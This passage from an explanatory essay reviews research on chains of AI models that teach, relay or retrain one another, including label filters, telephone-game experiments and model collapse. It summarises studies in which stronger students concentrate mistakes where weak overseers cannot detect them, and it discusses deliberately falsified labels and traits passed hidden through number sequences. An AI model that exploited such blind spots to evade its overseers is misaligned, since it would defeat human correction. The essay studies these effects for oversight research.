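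Refinement avoids most of this damage because it never uses the weak model's factual claims as labels. It depends on the strong model correctly inferring which features of the examples it is meant to learn, which is easy when the feature is talking like a pirate. If the model instead learned an accidental feature, such as the length of the examples, training on its own answers would reinforce the mistake.

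The researchers also tried an approximation of the confidence method, in which each question came with both the weak teacher's answer and the strong model's own. Content grades stayed between 6.1 and 7.9, but the style grade fell below 4 for three of the four teachers. Relying more on its own answers helps the strong model keep its knowledge, but it learns less from the teacher.

### Mistakes the teacher cannot see

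A weak teacher may notice a student's mistakes on subjects it handles well, but not on others, so oversight depends on where the mistakes fall as well as how many there are. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied whether weak-to-strong training pushes mistakes into those other subjects.

In one experiment, weak models taught stronger ones to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. The training was then repeated with a second goal that partly conflicts with the first, such as being helpful. The second version of the student got some harmlessness judgements wrong that the first version had got right. The deception score is the share of these new mistakes that fall on cases the strong model knows and the weak one does not. A model "knows" a case if it gives the right answer with at least 75% confidence after training on correct labels. If 40 of 100 new mistakes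 are of this kind, the score is 0.4.

Deception scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. In the final experiments, Yang and colleagues inserted one intermediate model between various weak teachers and the student, Mistral-7B. This raised the student's accuracy and consistently lowered its deception score, although the researchers call the effect limited. They suggest that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the weak teacher's does not, which leaves fewer cases where mistakes can go unnoticed.

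The experiment may have tested the chain under easier conditions than real development would. The intermediate model learned only to be harmless, and the conflicting goal of helpfulness appeared only in the last round. Developers would probably want every generation to be both helpful and harmless, so the conflict could cause new mistakes at each link.

The word "deception" also implies intent, which the experiment did not measure. In one example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The weak model gives the harmless answer a probability of 43%, while Mistral-7B gives it 99% after training on correct labels. After training on the weak model's labels, Mistral-7B gives it 53%, and when helpfulness is added as a second goal, 30%. When a student is that close to 50%, a second goal can change its answer even if the student has no plan to mislead its teacher. Yang and colleagues argue that stronger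 models do become more prone to deceive, because the score rose faster than the share of cases that only the strong model knew. That comparison shows that the mistakes were concentrated in those cases, which is a problem for anyone relying on the weak teacher, but it does not show that the student intended them.

The team also tried giving the student only the weak labels that were both correct and confident, but this did not reliably lower the deception score. Better labels can make a student more accurate without making its remaining mistakes easier to notice.

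### Filtering the labels at each link

Better labels made a chain more accurate in the most successful experiment of this kind. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) added a filter between each teacher and its student. The filter is a small neural network that estimates how likely each of the teacher's answers is to be right, and only the answers it rates most likely to be right become labels.

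The filter uses the teacher's internal activity at the end of its answer, not the answer's wording. This activity can contain signs of a mistake even when the teacher states the answer confidently. Researchers train the filter to detect these signs using examples of the teacher's right and wrong answers, so they must already know the correct answers to some questions. They then apply the filter to questions whose correct answers they don't use to train the student.

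The experiment used chess puzzles from the website Lichess and the Qwen3 family of open models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The chain began with Qwen3-0.6B and ended with Qwen3-14B. Results for the 4B, 8B and 14B models differ from those of direct training, so at least one other stage must have come before the 4B model. If that was Qwen3-1.7B, the next size up from Qwen3-0.6B, the chain had four links.

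The table shows the percentage of held-out puzzles on which each student found the recorded best move. The columns show successively larger students, all given the same kind of test.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from 0.6B, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, no filter | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One step from 0.6B, with filter | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
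| Chain, with filter | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the filter. For the 14B model, the chain alone adds 1.0 point to the unfiltered one-step result, the filter alone adds 6.0, and the two together add 10.1. The chain therefore adds about four points when the labels are filtered, but only one when they are not. A plausible reason is that unfiltered mistakes pass from teacher to student and cancel most of what the student gains from a more capable teacher. The filter removes many of these mistakes at each link before they can build up.

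Part of those four points comes from using a teacher closer in size to the student. When Qwen3-8B taught the 14B model directly with a filter, the student reached 46.1%, two points more than with the 0.6B teacher. The full chain added another two points. Its 8B teacher had learned from filtered labels, whereas the 8B teacher in the one-step test had received only brief training on correct answers.

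### How weak labels beat correct ones

Although the weak labels contained some mistakes, the chain's final student did better than one trained on correct answers, mainly because the two trained on different puzzles. Each received 50,000, but only the chain's puzzles had been filtered. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this in one-step training from the 0.6B model. When they kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the recorded solutions, the 14B student reached 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% it reached with the teacher's moves. Someone who had the correct answers could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing puzzles in the same way.

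The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, which may have helped the smaller students. But this doesn't explain the 14B model's result. When the researchers matched only the difficulty of its puzzles, it did slightly worse than the ordinary unfiltered student. Some of the teacher's supposed mistakes were actually good moves, and the chess program Stockfish often rated the teacher's move above the recorded solution.

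The correct-answer result is therefore a point of comparison rather than a true ceiling, so a student can recover more than 100% of the gap. The researchers also measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR measures it from the teacher's accuracy. In chess, the student's starting accuracy is 0%, because the untrained models often fail even to write a valid move.

This makes the chess task an easy test for weak labels. The 0.6B teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet the 14B model reached 38.1% after learning from its unfiltered labels, close to the 40.0% it reached with correct ones. Much of what the student needed to learn may have been how to write down moves, which even a poor chess player can teach. If a chain had to teach people's values instead, its students might start out knowing far less of what they needed.

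### What the filter needs

Each teacher in the chain needs its own filter to read the teacher's internal activity, and each filter has to be trained on answers known to be right or wrong. Lichess has enough puzzles to supply these answers at every stage, so the chain did not rely only on what its weakest model could pass on. Armstrong's chain would have no such answers for questions like whether to abolish inheritance.

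A filter trained on one set of questions can sometimes work on another. One trained on a large set of general-knowledge questions ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 92% of the time on five other sets in the same multiple-choice format. But a filter trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions did so only 56% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

The mathematics experiments come closer to what a chain would need, because the filter learned from easier problems and then judged answers to harder ones. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, about 69% of the answers the filter kept were right. The 4B student rose from 10.9% to 22.0% on problems from a difficult school competition, compared with 22.9% after training on correct answers. But 57% of the answers the filter kept came from the easiest group of problems, which made up 12% of those available. The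 students learned a lot, but the experiments covered only one step. A longer chain might keep selecting familiar problems, so that later students learn less and less about the hard ones.

If the labels were about what people want, a filter might also discard genuine but unusual requests, as agents can when they use general knowledge to correct messages. Uzunoğlu and colleagues raise the related concern that filtering could amplify the teacher's biases or suppress particular viewpoints.

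The filter also worked less well with the OLMo2 model family. The largest OLMo2 student solved 41.5% of chess puzzles after filtered one-step training, compared with 54.5% after training on correct answers. The researchers did not run the chain with OLMo2, so its success with Qwen3 may depend partly on features of the Qwen3 models.

### Setting an error limit for each link

A designer might want to choose the filter's cut-off so that the labels stay below a certain error rate. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe how to do this with a separate set of puzzles whose answers they know. They count the mistakes among the labels that pass the cut-off and add a safety margin to allow for chance. If *m* labels pass and *δ* is the accepted probability that the limit turns out to be wrong, the margin is

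√(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*m*))

The experiment used 3,000 puzzles, with *δ* set to 10% and a target error rate of at most 10%. The cut-off let through about 474 labels, which gave a margin of about five percentage points, so no more than about 5% of those labels could be wrong if the target was to be met. On new puzzles, the cut-off kept 16.1% of the labels, and the actual error rate stayed below 10%.

This margin is strictly valid only if the researchers choose the cut-off in advance. If they try many and pick the best, one may pass by luck. With a margin large enough to allow for the 3,000 cut-offs they considered, the lowest error limit they could guarantee was 15.1%. They suggest trying fewer cut-offs or using one set of puzzles to choose the cut-off and another to test it.

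In a chain of four links, if each link's limit on wrong labels has a 10% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 40%. Keeping the total at 10% would mean allowing only 2.5% at each link, which requires a wider margin or more questions with known answers. A limit on wrong labels doesn't limit the student's own mistakes, since the student may ignore a bad label or draw the wrong lesson from good ones.

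### When large models teach small ones

Researchers have also used intermediate models in distillation, where a larger model teaches a smaller one. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2020), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a small image-recognition model could learn less from a very large teacher than from a moderately large one. They added a "teacher assistant" of intermediate size, which learned from the large model and then taught the small one. This modestly improved the small model's accuracy.

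A year later, in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation Using Multiple Teacher Assistants*, Son and colleagues described a weakness of such chains that they called an "error avalanche". If each assistant learns only from the one above it, a mistake by an early assistant can pass to all the later ones, which add mistakes of their own. To address this, they had each model learn from all the larger ones, including the original teacher. During training they randomly left out some of these teachers, which kept the student from relying too heavily on any one of them.

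Both results fit the upward experiments. Smaller steps can make a lesson easier to learn, but a model that receives only its neighbour's output cannot tell an inherited mistake from part of the lesson. Going back to the original teacher improved the labels in Son and colleagues' chain, where that teacher was also the most capable. This remedy is harder to use in an upward chain, because the first teacher is the least capable. Its labels would probably make later models worse at chess, but if the lesson is what the client wants, her own words remain the best evidence at every link. A chain might therefore need to correct its facts from the most capable source and its aims from the original one.

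### Longer chains and less cooperative students

None of the upward chains in these experiments seems to have had more than about four links. In chains this short, the gains from using larger models can hide a small per-link loss that would matter in a chain of fifty links.

These experiments depended on known answers, which researchers used to train the first teacher, measure the students and, in the most successful chain, build the filters. Burns and colleagues add that their models had probably seen similar questions with human answers in their pretraining data. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, the team had an older image-recognition model teach stronger models pretrained on unlabeled images. The students still did much better than their teacher, so earlier exposure to answers can't fully explain such gains.

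The students in these experiments also had no instructions to mislead anyone, and nobody had reason to think they were trying to. A filter might not catch labels that a teacher falsified on purpose, because the filter would have learned from honest mistakes, and a teacher's internal activity may look different when it knows the right answer but gives another. Researchers could test this by training one teacher to mislabel a few chosen questions and checking whether the filters or later students stop the false answers from reaching the end of the chain.

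## Experiments on repeated retelling and retraining

Other experiments use chains whose members are all about equally capable, so any change in the message comes from passing it on.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett began this work with people, in the serial reproduction experiments he described in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, a second person read that version and did the same, and so on. English readers who passed on a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", made it shorter and more conventional. They dropped puzzling details or replaced them with familiar ones, such as changing canoes to boats.

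### Where a chain of learners ends

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result that explains this kind of drift. Each learner in their model starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule using data from the previous learner. It then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If all the learners share a prior, the chance that a late learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what data the first learner received.

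Suppose a client either insists on leaving her contract for free or would accept a small fee. Before hearing from her, every agent in the chain thinks it 80% likely that she would accept a fee. Everyone, including the client, chooses words that match what they believe 90% of the time and the opposite words 10% of the time. For an agent that hears "no fee", the probability that she insists on leaving for free is

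(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If the client insists on leaving for free, the first agent believes that she does 63% of the time, the second 43%, the fifth 23% and the tenth 20%. The tenth agent also believes this 20% of the time if she would accept a fee, so its belief is almost no evidence of whether she insists.

The chain settles with 80% of agents thinking a fee is acceptable and 20% thinking it unacceptable, because changes of belief between one agent and the next are then equally common in both directions. About 9.4% of the first group and 37.4% of the second have a successor who disagrees, and each of these shares is 7.5% of all agents. Griffiths and Kalish explain the result more simply by noting that the first message enters the chain once, but the prior acts at every link. The chain can avoid this result only if there is a message that no agent can ever misstate or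 misread.

The result changes if agents always adopt the likelier hypothesis instead of picking at random. An agent that hears "no fee" then always believes it, because 69% is more than half. Only slips in wording cause errors, and the chance that an agent believes either hypothesis slowly approaches 50% along the chain, instead of the prior. But if people chose the wrong words more than 20% of the time, an agent that heard "no fee" would still find it more likely that the client accepts a fee. The first agent would then conclude that she accepts one whatever she said, and so would all the others.

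It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to measure a model's prior, which should show in the later answers of a long enough chain of that one model. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that some models may decide deterministically, in which case the answers need not match the prior.

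In either case, a long chain of similar models could present the models' assumptions about what people want as this client's wishes. Chains of people behave similarly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations the chains settled on a straight rising line, whatever relationship they started with.

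### Language models playing telephone

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested six language models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, on 20 texts written by humans. A model rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it. A fresh copy of the model did the same to the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

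To work out where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on a fixed point, *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. For example, if *I* is 400 characters and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is 500 characters. A text of 1,500 characters would shrink to 700 after one chain and 540 after a second. The closer *s* is to zero, the stronger the attractor and the less the starting text matters.

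Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it without changing its meaning. Single-step tests could mislead. On one task, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. A developer who tests one link at a time could likewise choose the wrong model for a chain.

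None of these measures shows whether a text is still accurate. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with seven to nine billion parameters translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Another model then split each result into single claims and checked them against the original. In one news report, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 translations into Thai and back, the report described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

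Translating through French did much less damage than translating through Thai, probably because the models had seen more French in training and it is closer to English. When each round passed through both languages, and the researchers picked one of two models at random for each translation, about 6% of the claims were still right after ten rounds and 4% after 100. The loss had levelled off, but few correct claims remained by then. When models rephrased English text without translating it, accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds.

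Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, helped, as did a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail. With the temperature near zero, accuracy on the French route dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling.

### What survives a hundred retellings

Newer models can lose a lot of information too. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated this 100 times. The story, about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, contained 26 items of information. On average, fewer than nine survived. Nearly all the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the text stayed at about 50 words. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader did not restore the missing items.

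The city's name always survived, but half the hedges and claims were gone after one step. The original story reported a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", which a later version could present as plain fact or leave out. Of three views on data privacy described in one text, fewer than one remained on average. People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts. This is dangerous for a human at the bottom of a chain, who could become more confident in a report as it loses content.

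Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a certainty scale of 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4, with only a faint trace of their original order. A chain of learners with a shared prior would produce this pattern, but the result does not prove that the model works that way.

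Hedged claims may become more certain at each retelling. For example, a doctor's note that a shadow might indicate a disease could become, after a few agents, a statement that it does. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific findings and X-ray reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as to make it less certain. On the X-ray reports, one Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. On the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase.

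Instructions to preserve certainty reduced this distortion but didn't eliminate it. Making the models always choose the most likely next word, the extreme case of low temperature, made it worse. Low temperature had protected the facts in Mohamed and colleagues' translations, so a designer cannot assume that one setting protects every part of a message.

### When the telephone works

Ghafouri and Ferrara told agents to share the "important parts", which encourages omissions. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told every agent to pass on the complete message. Each message was a work brief with 12 invented facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions. After six steps with DeepSeek-v4-flash, readers of the final message could recover at least 97% of the facts in each of the five formats tested. When Zeng also told the agents to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly,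 readers recovered all the facts.

The same instruction was less effective with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. Recall was 96% after one step and 82% after six. With a fixed form of six named fields, recall started lower, at 80%, because the small model struggled to fill in the form. It then fell only about five points over the next five steps. Zeng suggests that a strong model could fill in the form and weaker ones could then relay it, though he did not test this.

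Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Depending on the format, the wrong name survived to the sixth step in 83% to 100% of the chains where he could make the change. It did no detectable damage to the other facts. The later steps could hardly have corrected the error, because nothing else in the message indicated the right name. An error that contradicts another fact might be easier to catch, or might corrupt the facts that depend on it.

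Instructions, model and chain length thus each explain part of the difference between losing two-thirds of a story and losing nothing. Six steps is a short chain, and Zeng's facts were short and explicit. A client's reasons or doubts are harder to copy word for word, and an intermediary in a chain across a capability gap usually has to explain the message as well as copy it.

### Training each generation on the last one's output

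Errors can also build up when researchers train a model on another model's output and then use the new model to generate the next training set. In an influential 2024 paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, because a model trained on few examples of something produces even fewer.

Suppose adults' heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A statistician measures 100 people, estimates the mean and standard deviation, and draws 100 imaginary heights from the estimated curve. A second statistician sees only those heights, estimates a new curve, and draws 100 more from it.

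Each estimate of the standard deviation is off by about 7%. These errors multiply, so a 7% rise followed by a 7% fall leaves the curve slightly narrower than it began. Over many generations the typical curve therefore narrows, even though each estimate of the variance is right on average. Its standard deviation is typically about 6 cm after 100 generations and less than 1 cm after 500. In the original population, one person in 160 is taller than 195 cm. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 6 cm, the proportion falls to about one in 65,000, even though nobody decided to leave tall people out.

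The mean also drifts. Its typical error is 1 cm after the first generation and would reach 10 cm after 100 generations if the standard deviation stayed at 10 cm.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the decline stops if researchers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. In the height example, each new batch of 100 then makes up a smaller share of the total. The batch drawn for generation *t* moves the mean by only about 1/*t* cm. Since the variances of these shifts add, the total variance in square centimetres is

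1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error never exceeds 1.3 cm, however many generations follow.

Another remedy is to combine the original data with only the latest output. If each generation uses the 100 real heights and 100 drawn from the latest curve, only half of the previous generation's error carries over, and the typical error of the mean settles at about 1.15 cm.

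Later work has focused on how well each remedy works. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), keeping every generation's output can fill the training set with so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. Adding only the latest output avoids collapse if it makes up a small share of the training set. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much training data is needed to prevent collapse, and notes that some researchers add fresh real data in every generation. Collapse is therefore avoidable in principle, but as of 2026 the right mixture of real and synthetic data for a large language model is still an open question.

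*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* connects model collapse to Griffiths and Kalish's theorem. If each model's prior biases affect what it learns from the data, collapse involves a drift towards those biases as well as chance losses. The paper also cites experiments on invented languages, which degenerated when people only had to learn them and pass them on, but kept enough structure to be useful when people also had to communicate with them. A chain of models might likewise preserve more if each generation had to use what it learned in a task it could fail.

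### Going back to the source

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested the value of access to the original evidence. Eight agents took turns at a small game with hidden rules. In one such game, the player has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next, who faced the same rules in a new starting position. The limit left enough room for a useful note. With one written by the game's designer, even the weakest model reached the goal in 96% of attempts, compared with less than 1% without a note.

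All six models learned less in such a chain than a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four attempts. Liu then changed one feature at a time. Giving each new agent the full record of earlier play removed the loss, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Keeping the 300-character limit but letting each writer consult the full record recovered most of the loss for the stronger models. Liu reports a recovery of 70% to 82% in the games where the loss was largest. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries instead of the full record.

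Liu told writers to record their evidence, revise the note they had inherited, or keep a list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, but none of these instructions helped much. A writer who has seen only one attempt cannot write down a rule that takes several attempts to discover.

The loss didn't occur in games that a model learned within two attempts or in games it couldn't learn at all. It was largest in games between these extremes, so stronger models lost information in harder games. This is worrying for chained oversight, where each agent works close to the limit of its ability.

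Access to the source changes how errors grow because each agent's mistakes no longer become the next agent's evidence. Suppose every agent in the fee example reads the client's own message instead of its neighbour's. If she insists on leaving for free, the tenth agent's chance of understanding this rises from 20% to 63%, the same as the first agent's. The shared prior still distorts each agent's reading, but the distortion no longer compounds along the chain. A second, independently worded message from the client can reduce this distortion. If both messages reject a fee, the probability that she insists on leaving for free rises from 69% to 95%.

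### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Keeping the source protects the intended message, but a model can also pass on traits that nobody meant to send. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example of their method. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a student model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

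Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Gemma model. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, with the same internal values before either received its special training. A likely reason is that the teacher's new trait slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training on those numbers then pushes the student in the direction the teacher moved, but only if both started with the same internal values.

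The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that keeps a model's original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. If so, other forms of training might not transmit traits this way. But the paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to the GPT results.

Subliminal learning matters most in a chain where each model is trained from the same base model. Someone who inspects the training data for an unwanted trait would find only numbers, and a filter that removes wrong answers might remove none of them. Switching to a different base model at some links should prevent traits from spreading this way, but it would also make neighbouring models less alike, which might make it harder for them to understand each other.
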